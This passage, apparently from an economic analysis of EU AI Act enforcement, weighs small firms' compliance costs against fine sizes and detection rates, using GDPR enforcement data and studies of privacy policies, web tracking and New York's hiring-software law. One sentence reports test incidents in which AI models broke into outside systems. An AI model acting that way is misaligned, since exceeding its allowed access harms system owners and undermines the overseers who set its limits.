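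The €10,000 in the example should be replaced with a real estimate, but there are few good ones, and most concern providers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems into line with the Act, and of up to 17% added to development costs. The trade association ACT refers to Commission impact assessments that put the cost for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. None of these figures measures what a business pays when it only uses somebody else's product.

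Only Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a vendor's guide, separates the roles. It multiplies guesses about staff time by cost, so its figures are rough at best, and vendors of compliance products benefit from high ones. It estimates that an SME that is only a deployer needs a fifth of one employee's time for four months. The break-even probabilities below are based on its estimates, applied to the example firm and treated as the cost of one year.

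| Role | Estimated initial cost | Break-even at the €60,000 cap | Break-even if the firm can lose €300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME that only deploys AI | €5,000–20,000, plus training | 8–33% | 1.7–6.7% |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | €15,000–40,000 | 25–67% | 5–13% |
| Provider of a high-risk system | €50,000–200,000 | 83% to never | 17–67% |

The €10,000 assumption is reasonable for an ordinary deployer but too low for one with a high-risk system. If a small provider's compliance costs are above €60,000, they exceed the largest fine it can receive for a breach, so the fine would not make compliance worthwhile even if the authority caught the provider every year. At €400,000, compliance would cost more than the example firm owns.

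These costs are mostly initial, so spreading them over time lowers the break-even probability. If a deployer of a high-risk system spends €15,000 to €40,000 once and the work lasts five years, its break-even probability at the cap falls to between 5% and 13%. By the same calculation, the provider's falls to between 17% and 67%. Frequent software updates would shorten that period, and maintaining logs and human oversight would add to the yearly cost.

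A firm can also obey the law without doing the full compliance work itself. The recruitment agency with the CV-ranking chatbot could buy a tool whose maker has already done the work required of a provider, or go back to reading CVs by hand. If reading them by hand adds €8,000 a year in wages, obeying the law costs the agency no more than €8,000 a year, however much the paperwork would cost. For many deployers, obeying the law is therefore cheaper than the estimates suggest, though not for a start-up whose only product is the high-risk system.

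Firms can also avoid the rules in ways that comply with the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. Yew and colleagues describe how a firm could add a person who nominally makes the final decision, then argue that its software is no longer autonomous enough to count as an AI system under the Act. If that argument succeeds, the firm avoids both the compliance cost and the fine. The risk to applicants might hardly change, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

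In Heyes's model, the compliance rate is the share of firms whose cost of complying is no greater than the expected fine. Suppose the yearly costs of small deployers are spread evenly between €5,000 and €20,000. With a detection probability of 10%, the capped fine of €60,000 gives an expected fine of €6,000, and about 7% of firms comply. If each firm had €300,000 to lose, the expected loss would be €30,000 and all firms would comply. With a detection probability of 1%, the expected losses are €600 and €3,000, and no firms comply in either case.

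## How often regulators catch and fine anyone

A firm with €60,000 at stake and a compliance cost of €10,000 a year has reason to obey the AI Act only if regulators fine at least one offender in six each year. The Act is too recent to show how often they will. The closest substitute is GDPR, which national regulators also enforce. It has applied to the same kinds of business since May 2018 and often covers the same conduct. Its enforcement records are incomplete, but they are good enough to show whether the detection probability is nearer 20%, 1% or 0.01%.

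### The size of a typical fine

The law firm CMS keeps a public list of GDPR fines. Its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counts 2,685 fines with a known amount, date and recipient between 2018 and 1 March 2026, 440 more than a year earlier. They total about €6.11 billion, an average of €2.28 million each.

Hardly any small firm pays a fine of that size. A single penalty, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, adds about €447,000 to the average. A few large fines dominate the official figures too. *Clarity in action*, the 2025 annual report of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, lists 2,161 fines for that year across the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, totalling €1.16 billion. (The report's text gives a total €15.2 million lower, exactly the difference that would result if someone had entered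 the Czech figure in Poland's row.) France and Ireland issued 88 of the fines, which made up 88% of the total value.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,400 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €139,500 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €78,800 |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
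| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |

Outside France and Ireland the average fine is about €69,000, and even that is misleading because one large fine can make up most of a country's total. The Czech authority, for example, issued five fines totalling €141,000, of which €131,000 was a single fine against a property company that had let a third party access its client database. The other four totalled about €10,000.

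The EDPB does not publish a median fine, but its totals suggest that the median is probably below €10,000. In ten countries, including Slovakia, Romania, Austria and Hungary, the average fine was below that amount. Those countries issued 951 fines, and at least 714 of them must have been under €10,000 to be consistent with the published totals. The median for all 2,161 fines is then below €10,000 if roughly three in ten of the fines elsewhere were that small, which seems likely given how many small fines Spain and other countries impose.

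The EDPB does not sort fines by firm size either, so the sector is the best available guide to size. CMS finds that fines on hotels, restaurants and bars are moderate, usually result from a badly placed or unexplained security camera, and mostly concern a single business. Fines on property firms are also low, and often for cameras. Regulators impose many small fines on private individuals and clubs, especially in Spain, which has led CMS's list for seven years running. Many Spanish fines on neighbours and bar owners are therefore well below the country's average of €139,500.

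The EDPB's table puts Slovakia and Germany ahead of Spain because it includes unpublished fines. In some countries publishing a decision counts as a penalty in itself, so authorities there don't publish most decisions. CMS added 440 fines to its list in about the same twelve months in which regulators reported 2,161, which suggests that only about one fine in five reaches the list. The missing fines are probably smaller than the published ones, since large fines on companies like Meta attract attention.

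If the typical fine for a small firm is a few thousand euros, it wouldn't deter the example firm even if it were certain.

### The chance of a fine once a case exists

Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities led to a fine, according to *Data Protection Day* (2025) by noyb, a privacy group that brings complaints and lawsuits on behalf of internet users. The cases include both complaints and investigations that the authorities opened themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19% and Cyprus at 3.12%. France fined in 0.10% of cases and the Netherlands in 0.03%. In Spain, which is known for fining, the authority received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines, a ratio of 2.5%.

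noyb wants more fines and has an obvious interest in a low figure, but it took the numbers from the regulators' own statistics. The difficulty is what they measure. The 1.3% is the chance of a fine given that a case exists. A company that breaks the law without anyone complaining never enters the calculation, so the rate overstates the risk to offenders in general.

An offender who becomes the subject of a case has a higher chance of a fine than this rate, because the rate includes complaints that are groundless, duplicate others, or concern a dispute that the two sides settle. Nobody has published the size of the difference. If half of all complaints had no merit, a guilty firm's chance of a fine would be 2.6%.

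Authorities can also impose measures other than fines. In 2025 the Danish authority reprimanded the national broadcaster for demanding users' names, and the Belgian authority fined the data broker Infobel €40,000 and ordered it to erase data. Both noyb's rate and the EDPB's table count only fines, so they understate the risk to a firm that a stop order could put out of business.

The chance of a fine means little without the amount. Slovakia has the highest chance of a fine per case, at 6.84%, but one of the lowest average fines, at €865 in 2025. Multiplying the two gives an expected fine of about €59 per case, though the figures come from different years.

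noyb blames the low rates on a lack of political will and points to the Netherlands, where the authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines. In 2023 the authority had almost €37 million to spend and imposed €1.98 million in fines. That is a fair warning to anyone who expects a larger budget to produce more enforcement by itself. It is less convincing as a measure of effort, because a regulator may prefer a few big investigations to hundreds of small ones. CMS records a Dutch fine of €290 million over drivers' data sent to the United States, which outweighs decades of fines at the 2023 level. For a small deployer, though, noyb's conclusion holds either way, since an authority that spends its time on multinationals isn't looking at small firms.

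### The chance of a fine for any one firm

A cruder estimate avoids the problem of unreported breaches by dividing the number of fines by the number of businesses, without counting cases. Regulators in the 27 EU member states issued 2,158 fines in 2025. If the EU has 30 million businesses, a round figure, that is 0.007%, or about one business in 14,000 a year.

This understates the risk to an offender, because the 30 million include firms that obey the law and firms that hardly touch personal data. If only one business in ten broke GDPR seriously enough to deserve a fine, each offender's chance of getting one would be ten times higher, or 0.07%. But the 2,158 fines include penalties on town councils, government agencies and private individuals, as well as repeat fines on the same company. Excluding these would lower the figure for small firms, perhaps by a lot in countries where householders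 with cameras receive a large share of the fines.

Slovakia, with about 5.4 million people, issued more fines in 2025 than Germany, with more than 80 million. On the generous assumption that every EU country fined at Slovakia's rate per person, regulators would issue about 45,000 fines a year across the EU's 450 million people, and any one business would have a 0.15% chance of being fined.

| Estimate | Chance of a fine | Expected fine at the €60,000 cap |
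|---|---|---|
| A Spanish complaint, 2022 | 2.5% | €1,500 |
| Any case in the EU, 2018–2023 | 1.3% | €780 |
| Any EU business in a year, at the Slovak rate | 0.15% | €90 |
| An offender in 2025, if one business in ten offends | 0.07% | €43 |
| Any EU business, 2025 | 0.007% | €4 |

The last column assumes the maximum fine for a firm with €2 million in turnover, so it is too high for all but the worst cases, but every figure is still far below the €10,000 the firm saves. If AI regulators do no better than data protection authorities, the detection probability stays below the 3.3% at which the cap begins to matter, so raising the cap would not change the firm's decision. The estimates would have to be wrong by a wide margin to change this conclusion. If 3 million businesses broke a rule, regulators would have to issue 500,000 fines a year to fine one in six of them, and about 100,000 to fine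 3.3%.

Those numbers sound absurd for data protection but are routine in traffic policing. noyb notes that Spain, leaving out Catalonia and the Basque Country, issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022. A camera measures speed automatically and the number plate identifies the owner, while a data protection officer has to read contracts and ask questions. Some AI Act duties might one day be checked automatically. For example, a regulator could scan published adverts for content that carries the provider's machine-readable mark but no visible label, though it could not check in the same way whether a recruiter supervises its hiring software.

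The risk also varies widely around the average. It is much higher than one in 14,000 for a restaurant whose camera points at a neighbour's garden, or for a firm that has just sacked an employee who knows about its software, and much lower for a firm with satisfied staff and no visible breach.

### How cases start

Under GDPR, a case begins when a person complains or when an authority opens one itself, sometimes at the request of an authority in another country. CMS describes complaints as one of the most important drivers of enforcement and says they usually arise from disputes with employees, unanswered requests for a copy of one's data, unwanted marketing and surveillance. In each of these situations, someone notices a sign of the problem, such as a camera, a marketing email or the lack of a reply.

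Companies also report themselves, because GDPR requires them to notify the authority of most personal data breaches, such as a hacked customer database. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports an average of 443 notices a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% from 363. That is about 162,000 a year, or 75 for each fine that regulators issued in 2025, and many of those fines were unrelated to any notice. According to CMS, authorities now treat such breaches as a reason to examine a company's security as a whole. The number of notices may fall, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to require them only for breaches that pose a high risk to people.

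Unprompted inspections are rarer. The EDPB coordinates one joint check a year on a single topic. In 2025 the topic was the right to have personal data erased. 32 authorities took part, and 764 organisations responded, including public bodies and large companies. That is fewer than one for every 39,000 businesses in the EU. The exercise produced useful recommendations and identified common mistakes, but any one firm is very unlikely to be checked this way.

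The AI Act's regulators will also depend on complaints. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to effective enforcement and invites anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to file one. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur will check samples of AI products and technical documents and use complaints to plan its inspections, according to its *Market surveillance* page. The sample checks mostly concern firms that make AI systems, so a small deployer that writes no documentation and sells no AI product would come to the authority's attention mainly through a complaint.

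This is a problem for the duties that fall on deployers, because few of their breaches leave a visible trace:

- A rejected job applicant cannot see that nobody supervised the software that ranked the CVs, or that the firm deleted its logs after a week.
- A viewer deceived by an unlabelled deepfake does not complain, since the deception worked.
- Call-centre staff may not know that software is scoring the emotion in their voices.
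- A person depicted in a nudified picture may well find out, and has every reason to go to the police.

The notices that the Act requires could help, because people who know that software helped decide their case can ask questions. But a deployer that skips the notice leaves people with no occasion to complain, which also hides its other breaches. A firm that intends to ignore Article 26 therefore has little reason to send one. Honest but careless firms that send the notice and then forget to keep the logs are more likely to be caught than firms that ignore the law completely.

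Employees are the most likely exception because they see which tools the firm uses and already complain under GDPR about how employers handle their data. But a sole trader has no employees, and in a firm of three the employer can easily tell who complained.

### Fines that shrink or go unpaid

Published figures show the fines regulators imposed, which can be more than firms paid. DLA Piper notes that companies have successfully appealed against fines in most of the countries it surveys, and that its total of €7.1 billion since 2018 may therefore be too high. The largest known reversal concerns Amazon, which Luxembourg's regulator fined €746 million in 2021, more than a tenth of DLA Piper's total. A Luxembourg court upheld the fine in March 2025, but according to CMS, a further ruling in March 2026 set it aside and sent the case back to the regulator.

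It is much less clear how often small firms win reductions. Hiring a lawyer is rarely worth it to dispute a few thousand euros, so small firms may pay without appealing, and most successful appeals may come from companies with large fines and legal budgets. If so, the figures for small fines are more reliable than the headline totals.

One mid-sized example comes from Denmark, where courts set the fine themselves. A district court fined the furniture retailer ILVA about €13,300 for keeping personal data too long. The dispute ran from 2018 to 2025 and led to the EU court's ruling on group turnover. Few small firms would choose to spend seven years on such a case, but a delay that long also weakens deterrence, because owners give less weight to a fine that is years away than to one due next month.

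The biggest gap in the record is data on unpaid fines. The EDPB's table does not list money collected, so it cannot show how many insolvent or vanished firms never paid. The share of fines that go unpaid could be substantial among small firms with few assets, and every uncollected fine lowers the expected fine further.

### Who enforces the AI Act so far

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities that enforce the Act, and most missed the deadline. In spring 2026, the Commission's official list of national contact points named eight of the 27 countries, and three of those appointments were still awaiting final adoption. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted the same eight in March.

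The Commission's list lags behind national law, so it somewhat understates progress. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and runs a widely used guide to the Act, checked each member state's legislation. On 17 June 2026 it found that nine had appointed both of the required types of authority, one to police the market and one to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had appointed neither. The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Italy was the only one of the EU's five most populous countries among them. Spain has had a dedicated AI supervision agency since 2023, but its implementing law was still a draft. Belgium and Greece had appointed neither type of authority.

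Germany's implementing law then came into force on 29 July 2026, four days before the transparency rules took effect. That day the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network agency that already regulates telecoms and energy, announced that it had become the country's market surveillance authority and the contact point for complaints.

By 1 September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had identified 72 bodies with a role under the Act in 30 countries, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Its database lists Austria and Belgium as having a central authority, but the Future of Life Institute had found no formal appointment in either country in June, so some entries may be designated in practice or expected rather than legally in place. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* presumably reaches its much higher figure by counting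 the many existing product and sector regulators that acquire a share of the work, and it warns that having so many authorities could fragment enforcement. For a small business, the number of authorities matters less than whether one of them has the staff to open a complaint about it.

Germany is one of the few countries with public figures on the staff and costs of AI supervision. The Bundestag's printed version of the bill estimates that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 33.2 full-time posts for specialist work and 9.8 for support, at a cost of about €6.2 million a year plus a one-time €3 million for equipment and other materials. The industry association Bitkom puts the additional staff for AI supervision at just over 60 and argues that they can handle the work only if the authorities themselves use AI extensively.

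If each of the 33 specialists did only inspections and completed ten full ones a year, the authority would complete about 330. The example firm would comply only if there were at least one inspection for every six firms. At that rate, 330 inspections would be enough for about 2,000 firms in a country with millions. If each specialist did fifty quick inspections instead, the total would be enough for about 10,000 firms. The same staff must also answer complaints, advise businesses and coordinate with other regulators, so the real capacity is lower.

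The AI Office in Brussels has more people but a different job. In July 2026, The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 staff, and described it as the evaluation unit. The closest official figure comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The two figures may refer to different units or dates, but both put the number of people evaluating the most powerful models at a few dozen. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* summarises a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended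 at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Those people are not looking for small deployers. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them that week as the Commission's first use of its new powers. Much of the press dated them to September because the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, as reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which came from the news agency AFP. The requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to an investigation. Nemko Digital's *EU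 AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says the letters to the 30-odd companies concerned copyright and the questions about security were separate, a distinction that AFP's report blurs.

The summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, shaped the early enforcement agenda. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the Act's first real trial. The Office's public reporting tools also focus on providers. Its complaint form covers providers it supervises, and its whistleblower channel is for people who work with providers.

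The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says enforcement of the bans and the transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, although Article 99 had already allowed fines for banned practices for a year. It also acknowledges that effective enforcement depends on member states appointing authorities and giving them enough resources. None of these notices and reports, the latest from 2 December 2026, mentions an Article 99 fine on a company of any size. An authority could have issued one confidentially, but that would deter only the firm that paid it. So far, the observed detection probability for small deployers under the AI Act is zero.

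## What firms did under GDPR and New York's AI hiring law

Many small firms spent money on GDPR compliance, although the break-even formula predicts that hardly any would if regulators fine about one business in 14,000 each year. *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026) notes that nobody publishes the share of firms that obey the regulation, so researchers measure what is visible from outside, mainly the text of privacy policies and the trackers that websites load. The nearest equivalent for AI is a New York City law on hiring software, which requires employers to publish information that researchers can look for.

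### The privacy policies of 75,000 German firms

GDPR requires a privacy policy to state certain facts, such as who holds the data, on what legal basis and for how long, and to state them in clear and plain language. An official can use a checklist to confirm that the facts are included, but neither the regulation nor the EU's Court of Justice has provided a way to measure plain language.

*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) builds a model on this difference. A firm pays a fixed cost to meet each demand, disclosure and readability. A regulator who audits the policy is more likely to spot missing facts than to prove that the language is unclear, and a regulator with little money can check only one of the two. The model predicts that firms will mostly comply on disclosure. It also predicts that extra money or attention from the regulator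 will improve readability more than disclosure, because firms are already disclosing the facts.

To test this, Ganglmair and colleagues collected 585,329 quarterly snapshots of privacy policies from the Internet Archive, covering 75,683 German firms between 2014 and mid-2021. Every firm had at least one policy from before May 2018 and one from after. Of these firms, 61.6% had fewer than ten employees, 36.3% were larger SMEs and 2% were large companies. No other study discussed here provides as much evidence on small firms.

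Ganglmair and colleagues estimate that when GDPR took effect, privacy policies grew by about 50% in the number of topics covered and almost 80% in the volume of required disclosure. Those figures are log coefficients read as percentages, which understates large increases. The exact increases are about 63% and 118%. The jump came in the quarter when enforcement began, and the law's adoption two years earlier had no such effect, so firms seem to have waited until they had to act.

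German privacy policies hardly changed in readability after GDPR. On the German version of the Flesch score, which falls as sentences get longer and words have more syllables, a text below 50 counts as difficult. The average policy scored about 36 before GDPR, and scores fell by 4% afterwards. Readability improved by 0.4% on a second index. Gambato and colleagues tried 33 indices and found that policies became harder to read on 22 of them and easier on seven. Fewer than three in ten policies would meet the minimum score that Texas sets for insurance contracts, and only a few in a hundred would meet the stricter minimum in Massachusetts.

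Ganglmair and colleagues found that large companies, which have lawyers and face bigger potential fines, did not account for the whole increase in disclosure. Small firms added relatively more topics to their disclosures than large firms did, and about as many words. Large firms did better only on readability. So small firms responded at least as strongly as large ones where a duty was specific and easy to check.

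Cost is probably one reason, since a small firm can copy or buy a standard policy, whereas clear writing takes skill and time. But cost can't be the whole explanation. With a one-in-14,000 chance of a €10,000 fine, the expected fine is about 70 cents, far less than the price of even a €50 template. Firms act on the risk they believe they face, and in May 2018 nobody knew how few fines would follow. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of the field, cites interviews suggesting that GDPR raised firms' estimates of the chance of a penalty. Customers, competitors and disgruntled employees can also notice when a privacy policy is missing, which makes its absence embarrassing as well as illegal.

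A longer policy does not prove that a firm handles data any differently. Sørum and Presthus, whose work Johnson describes, tested practice more directly by asking 15 firms for the personal data the firms held on them. Almost all answered quickly and sent data, but the replies fell short of what the law requires. Although the sample is tiny, the result resembles the German one in that firms did the visible part of compliance and were less careful about the rest.

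### What better-funded regulators achieved

Germany also allows a rough test of enforcement, because its 16 states share the same rules but each has its own data protection authority with its own budget. Firms in states with better-funded authorities did not disclose more. The readability of their policies fell slightly less on the Flesch score, but this result is significant only at the 10% level, and the second index shows no clear effect.

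The effect of an authority's budget is also small. Each additional euro per firm reduced the fall in readability by about 0.02 percentage points. Budgets in 2018 ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm, so moving from the lowest to the highest would offset about 0.8 points of a 4% fall. Comparing individual states provides little support for the theory. Readability fell in all 16, and almost twice as much in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the northeast, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the southwest, although authorities in the northeast were generally better funded.

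Ganglmair and colleagues also compared industries by how often the British data protection regulator had investigated them before 2018, assuming that German regulators would be interested in the same ones. The readability of policies fell by 4.5% in industries with no British cases, 4.8% in the middle group and 3.2% in those with the most cases per firm, so the decline did not shrink steadily as scrutiny increased. Johnson reports a larger effect from Koutroumpis and colleagues, who found that demand for cybersecurity staff rose by 52% in the British sectors that the regulator scrutinised more. Those sectors may also have hired more because they suffered more hacking.

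None of this shows that more money for regulators is useless. All the German budgets were small, and a difference of €39 per firm pays for very few inspections, so the study provides little evidence about a regulator that inspects one firm in six.

### Online tracking fell and then returned

A new privacy policy costs a firm little and loses it no income, but removing advertising trackers, the software that follows visitors from site to site, can cost a website much of its revenue. Johnson cites research in which advertising prices doubled when an advert came with a cookie that identified the visitor across sites, and argues that strict compliance may cost some businesses more than GDPR's maximum fine. Tracking is therefore a better test than privacy policies of whether firms comply when compliance is expensive.

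Websites responded strongly to GDPR at first. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after (*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, 2022). The sites, especially less popular ones, substantially reduced their connections to outside technology providers. Even sites that GDPR did not bind made cuts. But Johnson notes that in the same research, sites outside the EU with mainly non-EU visitors cut very little for those visitors. GDPR's effect outside the EU came mostly from European sites that changed their pages for everybody.

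Less popular websites often, though not always, belong to small firms. As with privacy policies, smaller firms seem to have reacted at least as much as larger ones when the law was new.

The cuts in tracking did not last. In a draft of *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022) followed 909 European and American news and media sites, large and small, visiting each repeatedly from European and American internet addresses until November 2019. Third-party cookies and tracking fell in both regions after May 2018, but tracking on the European sites rebounded several months later. The sites that cut tracking most, and for longest, had few European visitors and therefore little to lose. Sites that depended on European visitors either made no measurable change, sometimes claiming a "legitimate interest" in the data, or found workarounds over time.

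The abstract of the final version, which Lefrere and colleagues published in 2026, no longer mentions the rebound and emphasises that European sites reduced tracking and introduced consent requests at higher rates than American ones. Both findings can be true, since a site can track more than it did in the summer of 2018 but less than it would have without GDPR. Johnson lists four research teams, including Lefrere's and Peukert's, that saw this rebound, with websites returning to their earlier numbers of outside providers or cookies within a few months.

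Online advertising was growing quickly during those years, so the law could have held tracking down even if tracking returned to its old level. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) tried to separate the law's effect from this growth by comparing 67 European publishers with 227 from elsewhere between May 2017 and December 2019.

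| Average number of trackers per site | Before GDPR | After GDPR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU publishers | 16.6 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| Other publishers | 9.3 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

Tracking rose in both groups, but the European sites added about four fewer trackers than the others, with a wide margin of error (about 0.8 to 7.1). Miller and colleagues attribute this gap to GDPR and calculate that the law lowered tracking by 14.79%.

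The estimate also depends on what European sites would have done without the law. Miller and colleagues assume that both groups would have added the same number of trackers. If tracker counts had instead grown by the same percentage in both groups, the European sites would have reached about 35 trackers, and the law's effect would be 12 trackers instead of four. HEC Paris' *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, a summary for general readers, puts the reduction at a fifth. Miller and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 29,735 publishers and found a smaller reduction of about one tracker per site. That wider group probably includes many small sites with few trackers, so losing one could still be a large change.

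The trackers that disappeared were often the ones sites could most easily do without. The European sites had about two fewer trackers that collect and share personal data, and about one fewer for measuring visits, than they would have had without GDPR. The law had a limited effect on advertising trackers, which bring in revenue.

This pattern fits the theory from Becker's line of work better than the privacy policies do. According to Johnson, regulators did not fine the online advertising industry until the end of 2020. Websites cut back when they feared the new law, and then many stopped worrying. By 2019, about 90% of the sites in a study by Sanchez-Rola and colleagues, cited by Lefrere and colleagues, were placing tracking cookies before visitors could refuse.

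Some changes in conduct lasted. According to Johnson, Demirer and colleagues found that European customers of Microsoft's cloud service stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing in GDPR's second year than if they had followed the American trend, and the gap was growing. Regulators can't see these reductions from outside, but storing less data also saves money, so a firm that deletes old records has no reason to reverse the decision later.

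### Warnings with a deadline

If firms' fear of the regulator fades, a new warning should revive it. The French data protection authority gave websites until April 2021 to comply with its cookie rules. In one of the studies he reviews, Johnson and his co-authors found that websites reduced their use of outside providers around that date, as they had in May 2018.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tried a more targeted version in November 2023. It wrote to 53 of the country's 100 most visited websites, gave them 30 days to make rejecting advertising cookies as easy as accepting them, and warned that it would name those that failed to act. By the end of January 2024, about ten weeks later, 38 of the 53 (72%) had changed their cookie banners without being fined, and four more had promised to change theirs within a month, according to the ICO.

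A year later the ICO had examined the 200 most visited sites and raised concerns with 134 of them, before extending the campaign to the top 1,000. At least 81 of the 134 had not been among the first 53, so the publicity around the first letters had evidently not prompted them to fix their banners. Telling firms that their own sites had been checked worked much better than publicity about checks on other sites.

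That matters for small deployers because understaffed regulators rely on general deterrence, which looks weak here, while direct contact looks like a strong deterrent and costs little more than a letter. However, the test covers only very popular sites, which have more of a reputation to protect. A regulator would also need to know which small firms use hiring software before it could write to all of them.

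### Does GDPR work only where regulators enforce it?

In April 2026, Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* went further than the new study it covered. Its message to compliance managers was that a privacy law without active regulators leaves tracking close to what it would be with no law.

Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, used rented computers in ten countries to visit the same 525 globally popular websites, plus 525 popular local sites in each country except the United States. They counted how many tracking services each site contacted when the visitor clicked on nothing. On the global sites that loaded successfully everywhere, visitors from Germany and Spain encountered 4.8 trackers on average, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 encountered by visitors from the other countries. Since the websites were the same, the visitor's location must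 explain the difference.

Yu and colleagues also rated how actively each country enforces its privacy law. If enforcement were the deciding factor, countries with higher ratings should have less tracking.

| Enforcement rating | Country | Legal default | Level of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Germany, Spain | Ask first | Low |
| Medium | Australia, California | Track until the user objects | High |
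| Medium | Canada | Track until the user objects | Medium |
| Medium | South Korea | Ask first | Medium |
| Low | Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa | Ask first | Medium |

Tracking does not consistently fall as regulators become more active. By the study's rating, Australia and California have more active regulators than India and South Africa, yet more tracking. The legal default explains the differences in tracking about as well as enforcement does. The two countries with high enforcement also share the same law, so the effect of the law can't be separated from the effect of enforcing it. To support its headline claim, the study would need to include an EU country with a passive regulator and a country without a privacy law, and it has neither.

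The best support for the headline claim comes from South Korea. Its law requires consent much as GDPR does, but 75.9% of popular Korean sites connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8% showed a cookie banner. Many of these sites are probably breaking the law. Even so, local Korean sites had about the same average number of trackers as local Spanish ones.

All these sites are popular, even those on the local lists, which Yu and colleagues drew from a worldwide popularity ranking. Fewer than half the sites on the German list contacted any tracker. That is encouraging about well-known German websites, but it isn't evidence about small businesses' sites, such as a hairdresser's booking page.

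Johnson reports a fairer test of strictness, which compares countries under the same law. Several studies used a 2008 survey in which firms rated how strict their national data protection regulator was compared with others in the EU. Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. GDPR had larger effects where firms considered the regulator strict, even after the researchers accounted for differences in national income. The survey is old and measures regulators' reputations more than the number of fines, though reputation is what should matter if the theory is right.

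Johnson's review also reports a result directly relevant to capped fines. When he and his co-authors visited websites as a French user would, foreign sites with few European visitors had cut their outside providers more than sites that mainly served Europeans. Johnson attributes this to GDPR basing the maximum fine on worldwide turnover. A site with 2% of its visitors in Europe would risk a fine based on all its revenue to protect 2% of it, so it has more reason to comply than a European site, which would risk the same fine to protect nearly all its revenue.

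If that is correct, firms respond to the size of the possible fine relative to what they gain by breaking the rule. The AI Act's lower maximum for small firms reduces that ratio. The result does not prove that the cap will do harm, because obeying is also much cheaper for a foreign site with few European visitors. Such a site might have obeyed even under a much smaller fine.

### New York City's law on hiring software

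New York City's Local Law 144 is a test case for small fines on businesses that use AI. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer or recruitment agency that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for sex and race bias. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The law makes no exception for small employers.

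The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and so does each failure to notify a candidate. An employer who used an unaudited tool for a full year could owe between $182,500 and $546,500 for the missing audit alone. Within two months at the top rate, the total would pass €60,000, the AI Act's maximum for a firm with €2 million in turnover, so on paper a small employer faces larger penalties in New York than in the EU.

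Suppose an audit and the paperwork cost an employer $10,000 a year. If the city charged the highest rate for every day of the year, complying would save money only if the chance of being caught were above 1.8%, or about one in 55. If the city charged for only one violation, the fine would be $500, and complying would cost $9,500 more than that even if the city caught every offender.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and candidate notices that New York's AI hiring law requires employers to make available. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

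An employer with no audit on its website may still be obeying the law, so these figures don't measure compliance. It may not use such software, or it may have judged that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. An agency that ranks CVs with software but says it gives the score, the interview and the references equal weight falls outside the law. Nobody outside the agency can check whether its recruiters consider anything besides the score.

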